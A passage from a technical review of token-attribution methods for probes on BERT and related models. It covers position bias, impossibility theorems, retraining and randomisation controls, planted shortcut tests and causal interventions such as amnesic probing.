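| "table", "the", full stop | 0.39 (0.18) | 0.24 (0.11) | 0.04 (0.02) | 0.30 (0.16) |
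| Full stop, comma | 0.53 (0.37) | 0.66 (0.36) | 0.06 (0.06) | 0.01 (0.04) |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.44 (0.30) | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.34 (0.16) | 0.56 (0.34) |

Gradient times input was less biased than plain gradients in nine of the twelve comparisons and more biased in only one. Across all six methods, ModernBERT tended to have weaker biases toward positions but stronger ones toward particular words, so the newer model was no clear improvement.

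BERT's scores mostly favoured positions near the end of the sequence. The same tendency appeared in a second experiment, in which classifiers judged with over 98% accuracy whether a text described causes and effects. Each text had three sentences, and the data included all six orders of those sentences, so the strongest cue should have been in each position equally often. BERT's highest-scoring token was in the last sentence slightly more often than expected, especially in texts without causal statements.

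Kamp and colleagues attribute the bias partly to the methods, because different methods gave different patterns for the same model. This is good evidence that at least some of the methods introduce bias. But even the output of a classifier that performs at chance may really be more sensitive to late tokens, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the two explanations.

The late-position bias might seem to undermine the finding that [SEP] and the full stop score highly on sentence length. There are several reasons for caution:

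- Kamp and colleagues excluded [CLS] and [SEP] from their rankings, so the results say nothing directly about [SEP].
- They studied fine-tuned classifiers, not probes on frozen vectors. With a mean-pooled probe, whose gradient is the same for every token, a preference for late positions could only come from the token vectors.
- In the 2021 study, the leading tokens depended on the task. A fixed preference for the end of the sentence would have favoured [SEP] and the full stop on Tense and CoordInv too, but the leaders there were verb endings and conjunctions.

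Position bias could still have raised the full stop's score, since the full stop usually comes near the end of the sentence. The most direct control is to shuffle the labels, retrain the probe with several seeds and compute the scores again. If the full stop ranks first in 40% of sentences with real labels and 35% with shuffled ones, most of its prominence is unrelated to the task. If it ranks first in only 5% with shuffled labels, position bias is a poor explanation.

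### Disagreement between methods

Gradient times input and integrated gradients must give the same scores for a linear probe's logit if both use a zero baseline, so if the scores differ, either the baselines differ or the code has a mistake. If the probe has a hidden layer, or the scores are traced back through BERT, the two methods may differ even with the same baseline and correct code.

Agreement between attribution methods is limited evidence that their scores are right, because similar methods can share a fault. Wu and Ong compared four methods on BERT models fine-tuned for sentiment. The gradient norm and their version of gradient times input picked out nearly the same words. On one set of film reviews, the top three for both were "mess", "slick" and "disturbing". But both scores are vector lengths, which discard the sign, so they can't distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence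 against it. A method that traces attention weights ranked "in" second, and deleting the words it scored highest reduced accuracy hardly more than deleting words at random.

Gradient scores can also do worse than a random choice of tokens. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) kept only the top-scoring fifth of the tokens in a text, measured how much of a language model's prediction remained, and compared the result with 50 random sets of the same size. Gradient scores beat the random sets less than half the time in 14 of the 28 combinations of seven models and four English tasks, while attention scores did so in 4. The gradient method often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence, such as "a" in a review containing "gorgeous". However, its win rate was between 39% and 50% in 13 of the 14 cases, so in most of these cases the scores were closer to uninformative than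 misleading. The results also depended on whether the researchers deleted or replaced the other tokens.

When two attribution methods give different scores for a probe with a hidden layer, it is useful to find the sentences where they differ most and directly test the tokens whose scores conflict. Averaging the scores would only hide the difference.

### Impossibility theorems and their limits

Some of these failures are unavoidable for sufficiently flexible models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

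An integrated gradients score doesn't show whether a small increase in the input would raise or lower the output. For example, two functions of one number might both equal 0 at the baseline of 0 and 1 at the input of 1. The first rises steadily, while the second climbs to 2 at the halfway point and is falling when it reaches the input. Integrated gradients gives the input a score of 1 in both cases, but increasing the input slightly would raise the first output and lower the second.

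Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this ambiguity is general. Suppose someone uses the score to decide between two hypotheses about how a model responds near an input. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the test gives the right answer when each hypothesis is true, measured for the least favourable model. For any test based on such scores,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

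Random guessing reaches this limit. The proof assumes that the models considered can behave in any way near the input and still take a suitable piecewise linear shape elsewhere, which is realistic for large neural networks. In experiments on eight datasets, integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

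Bilodeau and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't apply to linear models, so it doesn't affect the token scores of a linear probe's logit. But they proved that even for a family of simple one-variable polynomials, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. If the probe has a hidden layer, a positive integrated gradients score for "##ed" means that the token raised the output relative to the baseline, with interactions shared out along the path, but not that strengthening the vector a little would raise the output further.

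For very small changes, the plain gradient answers that question reliably. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a model responds to small changes in ten features, provided its output can't change too fast. That many runs is feasible for a probe because BERT doesn't have to run again. But the number of runs needed can grow exponentially with the number of features, so searching every direction of a 768-number vector is impractical. A more practical test is to try a few meaningful replacements, such as replacing the vector at "broke" with the vector at "breaks".

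*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some predictions on other inputs that the model's output alone does not rule out. A gradient is informative for linear functions, because the gradient and one output determine the whole function. It becomes uninformative if the function may also contain wiggles, however small, since a wiggle can give the function any slope at one point while hardly changing its values. It is informative again if there are limits on how steep the function can be and how fast its gradient can change.

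Gradient scores are informative by this standard for a linear probe, and for a small sigmoid probe with a known limit on its weights, since that limits how fast its slopes can change. A useful limit is much harder to establish for a path through BERT's 12 layers, which is another reason to treat scores for input words with more caution than scores for layer positions. The standard is also easy to meet, because scores only have to rule out a few predictions very close to the input.

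*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contrasts its theorems with those of Bilodeau and colleagues, pointing out that a single group of correlated features is enough to make standard attribution fail, even for very simple functions. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. If a sentence has several past-tense verbs, one score for the whole group may describe the probe better than separate scores that depend on how the method divides the verbs' joint effect.

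Correlated features also make rankings unstable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that when equally good models rank correlated features in opposite orders, no ranking can at once match each model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. Retraining changed the order of some features in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They recommend averaging scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting features as tied where their order isn't stable.

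Retraining a linear probe with weight decay on a new sample of sentences can change the ranking of token types, because BERT's dimensions are correlated and attention copies the same information into several tokens. Changing only the random seed should not affect the ranking. Mohebbi and colleagues partly addressed the sampling problem by retraining on a tenth of the data. Retraining on 25 random samples would show which token types keep their rank, and any two whose order keeps changing should share a rank.

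## Checking the scores

The checks below are ordered from least to most demanding. Each helps answer one of the three earlier questions: (1) what a classifier can predict from BERT's vectors, (2) what this particular probe uses, or (3) what BERT itself uses.

| Check | What has to run again | What it can show | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a token from the average | The probe | How much the output depends on that token's vector | 2 |
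| Retrain the probe | Probe training | Whether the scores are stable | 2 |
| Randomise the probe or the labels | Probe training, for new labels | Whether the scores have anything to do with the task | 2 |
| Randomise the encoder | BERT and probe training | What BERT's own training adds to the vectors | 1 |
| Plant a known signal | BERT and probe training, on altered data | Whether a method finds a cue that certainly matters | 2 |
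| Intervene on the language model | The model, with altered vectors | Whether its own predictions depend on something | 3 |

### Removing a token from the average

With a mean-pooled probe, a researcher can remove a token from the average and measure how far the logit falls. There are two ways to do this, and they can give different results for the same token.

One check is to set the token's vector to zero and still divide by *n*. A linear probe's logit then falls by exactly the token's gradient-times-input score, so the check confirms the scores of any linear probe, even one trained on random labels. It can catch mistakes in the code but doesn't provide independent evidence for the scores.

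The other way is to drop the token and average the remaining *n* − 1 vectors. The logit then falls by

$$z - z_{-i} = \frac{w \cdot h_i - w \cdot \bar h}{n-1}$$

The numerator is the token's projection minus the mean projection of the sentence. In the three-token example, that mean is 1.

| Token | Projection | Fall in logit when zeroed | Fall in logit when dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 0.833 | 0.75 |
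| B | 0.5 | 0.167 | −0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Zeroing B lowers the logit, but dropping B raises it from 0.5 to 0.75. B's projection is positive but below average, so removing it raises the average and the probe favours "past" more strongly. One advantage of dropping tokens is that adding the same vector to every token doesn't change the result. But the falls in the logit from dropping each token in turn always add up to zero, so they can't divide the logit among the tokens. They can also be calculated from the projections, so they aren't independent evidence either.

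Dropping a token also changes the divisor in the average, which matters when the probe predicts sentence length. If the probe estimates length from how much averaging has shrunk the contribution of [SEP], dropping any other token will change the estimate, even if that token's vector contains nothing relevant to length.

Removing a token is a real test of the scores when the probe has a hidden layer. For the probe with two hidden units, zeroing A's vector lowers the logit by 0.273, zeroing B's lowers it by 0.083, and zeroing C's raises it by 0.114. Ranked by absolute change, the order is A, C, B. Gradient times input ranked the tokens C, A, B, and integrated gradients ranked them A, B, C. Neither matches the removal order, but all three methods agree on the sign of each token's effect.

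Removal tests can also mislead, because an input can turn out to be dispensable even though the model used it. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) call this hindsight bias. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, they trained a small network to classify whether a sequence has more of one digit than another. When the sequence is 8 8 3 1 3 9 and the digits to compare are 8 and 1, the network gives the same answer if everything but one 8 is removed. A search for the smallest sufficient input therefore attributes the answer to one 8, although the network was over 99% accurate and must have counted both digits.

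The researchers could work out the correct attribution for this network by inspecting its hidden states. By one measure of distance from that attribution, an exhaustive search over which inputs to remove did no better than integrated gradients. They also trained a replacement vector instead of using zero, because a zero vector may itself carry information. For a BERT probe, the average token vector is a simpler replacement. If the probe is linear, replacing token vectors with the average gives the same scores as gradient attribution with the average as its baseline.

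### Retraining the probe

Mohebbi and colleagues retrained their probes on 10% of the data, or 10,000 sentences per task, and recomputed the token scores. For each test sentence, they correlated the new scores with the old ones. The table shows the correlations, averaged over sentences and layers.

| Task | Pearson correlation | Spearman (rank) correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SentLen | 0.80 | 0.71 |
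| Tense | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| ObjNum | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| BShift | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| CoordInv | 0.63 | 0.54 |

The Pearson correlation was at least 0.90 in the best layer for each task. Mohebbi and colleagues conclude that the regularities are in BERT's vectors, "nullifying the possibility of the classifier playing a major role".

The correlations show only that the scores are fairly stable. Both probes have the same architecture and training procedure, so they can share the same faults. If weight decay favours dimensions with large values, it does so in both. If the parser labels names ending in "s" as plurals, both probes can learn the mistake. With 10,000 sentences, the probes can also memorise words, since a token that occurs in 1.3% of sentences still appears in about 130 of them.

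A single extreme token can also produce a high Pearson correlation. Suppose a sentence has the vectors A = (0, 1), B = (0, −1) and [SEP] = (10, 0), and two probes have the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first probe's projections are 1, −1 and 10, and the second's are −1, 1 and 10. The probes rank A and B in opposite orders, yet their scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.94 because [SEP] dominates both. The rank correlation is only 0.5. A similar effect may explain part of the gap between 0.84 and 0.67 on Tense.

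Two comparisons would make the figures easier to judge. The correlation between probes trained on separate large samples would show how much agreement to expect at best, and the correlation between a real probe and one trained on shuffled labels would show how much comes from the token vectors alone. If the shuffled-label correlation were 0.5, a correlation of 0.60 on ObjNum would mean little.

### Randomising the probe, the labels or the encoder

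In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) made comparisons of this kind for classifiers built on BERT and three related encoders. They trained each classifier twice, changing only the random starting weights of the layers on top of the encoder. They also randomised those layers in a trained classifier to create an untrained version.

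They then listed the highest-scoring quarter of the tokens in each text and divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. Two random lists would overlap by about 14%. The table gives the averages over four encoders and four datasets.

| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 67% | 64% |
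| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

When ranked by gradient norm, a trained classifier's top tokens matched an untrained classifier's as closely as they matched another trained classifier's. This is probably because the trained and untrained classifiers share the same encoder, and the gradients of both pass through it.

Zafar and colleagues also replaced tokens with an "unknown" token, starting with the highest-scoring one, until the prediction changed. Even for untrained classifiers, this took fewer replacements than replacing tokens in random order. So attribution scores can pass a removal test even when the classifier has learned nothing about the task. The researchers recommend always running such tests on an untrained model for comparison.

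*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) got better results when it repeated the comparison with a training procedure designed to make explanations more robust. The overlap was 41% to 56% between trained classifiers and 12% to 28%, which is close to chance, between trained and untrained ones. How a test removes words also matters. *Double Trouble* (2021) randomised the last layer of BERT classifiers and checked how often a word's score changed sign. Scores based on replacing the word with a language model's suggestions changed sign less often than scores based on deleting it, so they were less sensitive to what the classifier had learned.

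These results don't carry over directly to a mean-pooled probe scored at the layer it reads, because its gradient doesn't pass through the encoder. But random weights are still informative there. If the weights are independent, with mean zero and variance *s*², the expected square of a token's projection is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w \cdot h_i)^2\big] = s^2\,\|h_i\|^2$$

On average, a random probe gives larger absolute scores to tokens with longer vectors. A researcher can compute scores for a hundred random probes in seconds, without any training. If [SEP] has the highest score as often with random weights as with trained ones, vector length is enough to explain its rank.

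Retraining the probe on shuffled labels, much as Kamp and colleagues did with fine-tuned classifiers, is a stronger check because it keeps the effects of training. A token type's score is evidence that it matters for the task only to the extent that it exceeds the score from shuffled labels. The control tasks that measure a probe's capacity to memorise words can also help check the scores. If every sentence takes the random label of its first word, that word is the original source of the evidence, so scores traced back to the input should be higher for it than for other tokens.

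Randomising BERT itself instead tests how much of the result depends on what BERT learned. The token vectors from a random encoder still contain plenty of information, including sentence length and word identity.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for readable features in three language models and in versions of them with random weights. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 and the random ones 0.60 to 0.68. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between words' starting vectors, which pass through the random layers. The random models had almost no usable features, and the one that an unsupervised search found responded to the unrelated terms "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo".

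Some measures don't distinguish trained models from randomised ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's vectors as combinations of a few active features, on both kinds of model. It then used another language model to test how well short descriptions of the features predicted where they were active. The scores for trained and randomised models overlapped, and fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced the input word vectors with random draws.

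If "##ed" or "a" ranks high, its rank should be compared with its rank in a BERT with random weights. The identity of either token alone gives some information about the label. If the tokens rank equally high in both models, their scores are weak evidence of what BERT learned. The comparison should also include the accuracy of each probe, because even a probe near chance produces a list of top tokens.

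### Planting a known signal

None of these checks shows that the highest-scoring token is the right one. To test that, the researcher needs a case where the right token is already known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created such cases in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by adding artificial tokens to real film reviews and online comments.

They sampled texts from a dataset, inserted the artificial tokens at random positions and set the label by a rule, whatever the text said. These examples made the training data 20% larger. There were three kinds of rule:

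- One token determines the label.
- One token determines the label, but only if a particular other token is also present.
- Two tokens are present, and their order determines the label.

Two tests confirmed that the classifiers used the planted tokens. On new texts with planted tokens, BERT's accuracy was at least 99.7%. A classifier trained only on the original data got 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in them indicated the label.

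The researchers then measured precision, the share of the top one or two tokens in each text that were planted. They did this for each of the three rules on three datasets, giving nine combinations.

| Method, on BERT | Precision with one planted token | Range over all nine combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 on all three datasets | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.29–0.59 |
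| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.29–0.59 |
| Integrated gradients of the logit, [MASK] baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.99 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies of each text | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–1.00 |

The gradient norm was clearly the best method for BERT. The result was almost the reverse on LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. There, gradient times input found every planted token under the one-token rule, while the gradient norm found only about half of the tokens under the two-token rules. Bastings and colleagues conclude that a method's success with one model or a simple cue doesn't guarantee its success with another model or cue.

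Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision in all nine BERT combinations, whether integrated gradients used 100 steps or 1,000. LayerNorm is probably the reason, because shrinking all the starting vectors towards zero hardly changes its output. The gradients along the path then all point in the same direction, so averaging them gives the same token ranking as using only the gradient at the end. The cancellation that LayerNorm causes at this point may be why both methods did badly.

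If that explanation is right, the poor result is a reason to distrust plain gradient times input for scoring words in the sentence, but not for scoring the token vectors a mean-pooled probe reads, because no LayerNorm lies between those vectors and the probe. The recommendation to use the gradient norm doesn't apply at that layer either, because it gives every token the same score there.

The experiment is also limited because Bastings and colleagues trained each classifier once and their planted cues were perfectly reliable. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens object in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) that such tests cover only extreme cases. They put actors' names into film reviews so that one name went with positive reviews and another with negative ones, and trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews.

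With these names in only 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% when the text named the "positive" actor. At a frequency of 0.1%, a name that matched its label only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by 4 points. Frequency thresholds such as the one in the 2021 study could therefore exclude rare words that strongly affect predictions.

Eshuijs and colleagues then traced how GPT-2 processed the names and identified a path that token scores alone couldn't have located. A few attention heads in the last layers had the largest effect. When the text contained a neutral name, copying in the "negative" actor's activations along this path reproduced 57% of the loss of accuracy on positive reviews.

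To test the scores for a layer of frozen BERT, a researcher can plant a signal directly in that layer's token vectors, adding a fixed vector at one random position in past-tense sentences and subtracting it at one random position in present-tense sentences. If the probe has come to depend on the planted vector, the scores should single out that position. Inserting a chosen word into some of the training sentences and letting it determine the tense label would make the scores harder to check, because attention would spread information about the word to other positions. By layer 9, the probe might read the cue from [SEP], so the researcher would not know which position the scores should single out.

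### Intervening on the language model

All the checks so far concern the probe or the information available to it. To find out what the language model uses, we have to change something inside the model and measure the model's output. Elazar and colleagues did this for BERT with a method called amnesic probing. They deleted a property by training a linear classifier to predict it, removing the directions the classifier used, and repeating this on what remained until prediction was no better than always giving the most common answer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

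| Deleted property | Directions deleted, out of 768 | Word prediction afterwards | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependencies | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Broad parts of speech | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Types of name | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Starts of phrases | 36 | 94% | 94% |

Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probing accuracy and the damage from deletion across these five properties and the ends of phrases, though six properties are few for such a test.

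Deleting 738 of 768 directions leaves very little of the vector, so the result for dependencies is hard to interpret. With their more precise method, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues had to delete only 45 directions to remove detailed part-of-speech information. Word prediction accuracy fell to 65%, compared with 94% after random deletions. When they restored the correct labels and retrained the output step, accuracy rose to about 97%, which suggests that the missing labels had caused most of the loss.

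Amnesic probing tests only whether a property matters. In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether an attribution method had found the right parts of the model. Their probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from layer 7 of GPT-2. They increased each of 116 features in turn, measured how much this changed GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful", and compared the change with the feature's attribution scores.

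The attribution methods agreed better with each other (0.42 to 0.80 for the probe with a hidden layer) than with the size or direction of the changes in GPT-2:

| Score | Correlation with size | Correlation with direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, all three attribution methods | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear probe, weights alone | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Hidden layer, SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Hidden layer, integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
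| Hidden layer, gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only four of these correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests: 0.26, 0.41 and both values of 0.28. When the researchers instead made ten random draws of 20 features, none of the 150 tests was significant after a pooled correction. They conclude that agreement between attribution methods can't replace a causal test.

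That conclusion is sound, but the failure to predict direction has a simpler explanation in the linear case. A feature's average score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average activation in the test sentences and in the baseline sentences. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the difference is mostly sampling noise, and its sign is close to random. Neither the weights nor the scores for individual sentences have this problem. The weights predicted direction much better, but the individual scores still predicted it only weakly.

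The experiment also compares scores that explain the probe with interventions that measure GPT-2's choice of words. With a linear probe, the scores describe the probe's output exactly, so a poor match between the two means that the probe and GPT-2 rely on the features in different ways.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also made 100 pairs of sentences for each of two edits with a known effect. One edit added a clause such as "it was wonderful." to a neutral sentence, and the other deleted a sentence's only emotional word. They used AUROC to test whether attribution scores could pick out the features that had changed. AUROC is the probability that a changed feature scores higher than an unchanged one, so chance is 0.5.

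The AUROC was 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions, although GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletion pairs. The researchers suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single change is large enough to detect. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, and the absence of a word such as "not" may affect a prediction without showing up in any token's score.

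In August 2026, Palit and colleagues tested whether the features behind a probe's output also affect the text the model generates. Working mainly with Gemma-2-2B, they traced which features contributed to a linear probe's score for a prompt and, separately, which contributed to the model's next token. They then switched off the features they had traced only to the probe's score.

| Concept | Probe score before | Probe score after | Next token changed |
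|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 | 0% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 | 0% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% |

Switching off the features found only in the next token's graph had the opposite effect. It changed the token in 92% to 100% of cases but moved the toxicity score by less than one point, even though it removed almost twice as many features.

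For toxicity, this is strong evidence that a probe can depend heavily on features that don't determine the next token. But part of the contrast comes from how the researchers chose the features. Any feature with a large effect on the next token was likely to be in that token's graph, which excluded it from the probe-only group. Features in both graphs mattered to the probe just as much. Switching them off lowered the toxicity score to 36.5 and changed 38% of the tokens. Even when the next token stays the same, its probability or the later text may change.

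The results for the other concepts are less clear. For truthfulness, the shared features mattered far more than the probe's own features. Intervening on the shared features lowered the score from 41.9 to 2.9 and changed 67% of the tokens. The reasoning probe gave all the test prompts negative scores, and the intervention moved them only slightly towards zero.

In a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, the toxicity score fell from 0.43 to −0.10 even though no tokens changed. The truthfulness score hardly moved, but that probe was only 55% accurate and had about 11 features of its own. The sentiment score went from −0.47 to 2.40, which is about five times as far from zero as it began, although Palit and colleagues describe the change as a rise towards zero.

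A similar intervention could test the 2021 token scores in BERT. In "the boy broke a [MASK] .", the article "a" requires the singular "glass", not "glasses". A researcher could delete the direction for grammatical number from the layer 6 vector at "a", run the remaining layers, and compare the probabilities of the two nouns. Repeating this at low-scoring tokens, and with random directions at "a", would show whether a vector with a high score for the probe also affects BERT's prediction. A small effect at layer 6 could mean that attention had already copied the information to [MASK], so the test should start at layer 1 and cover every layer.
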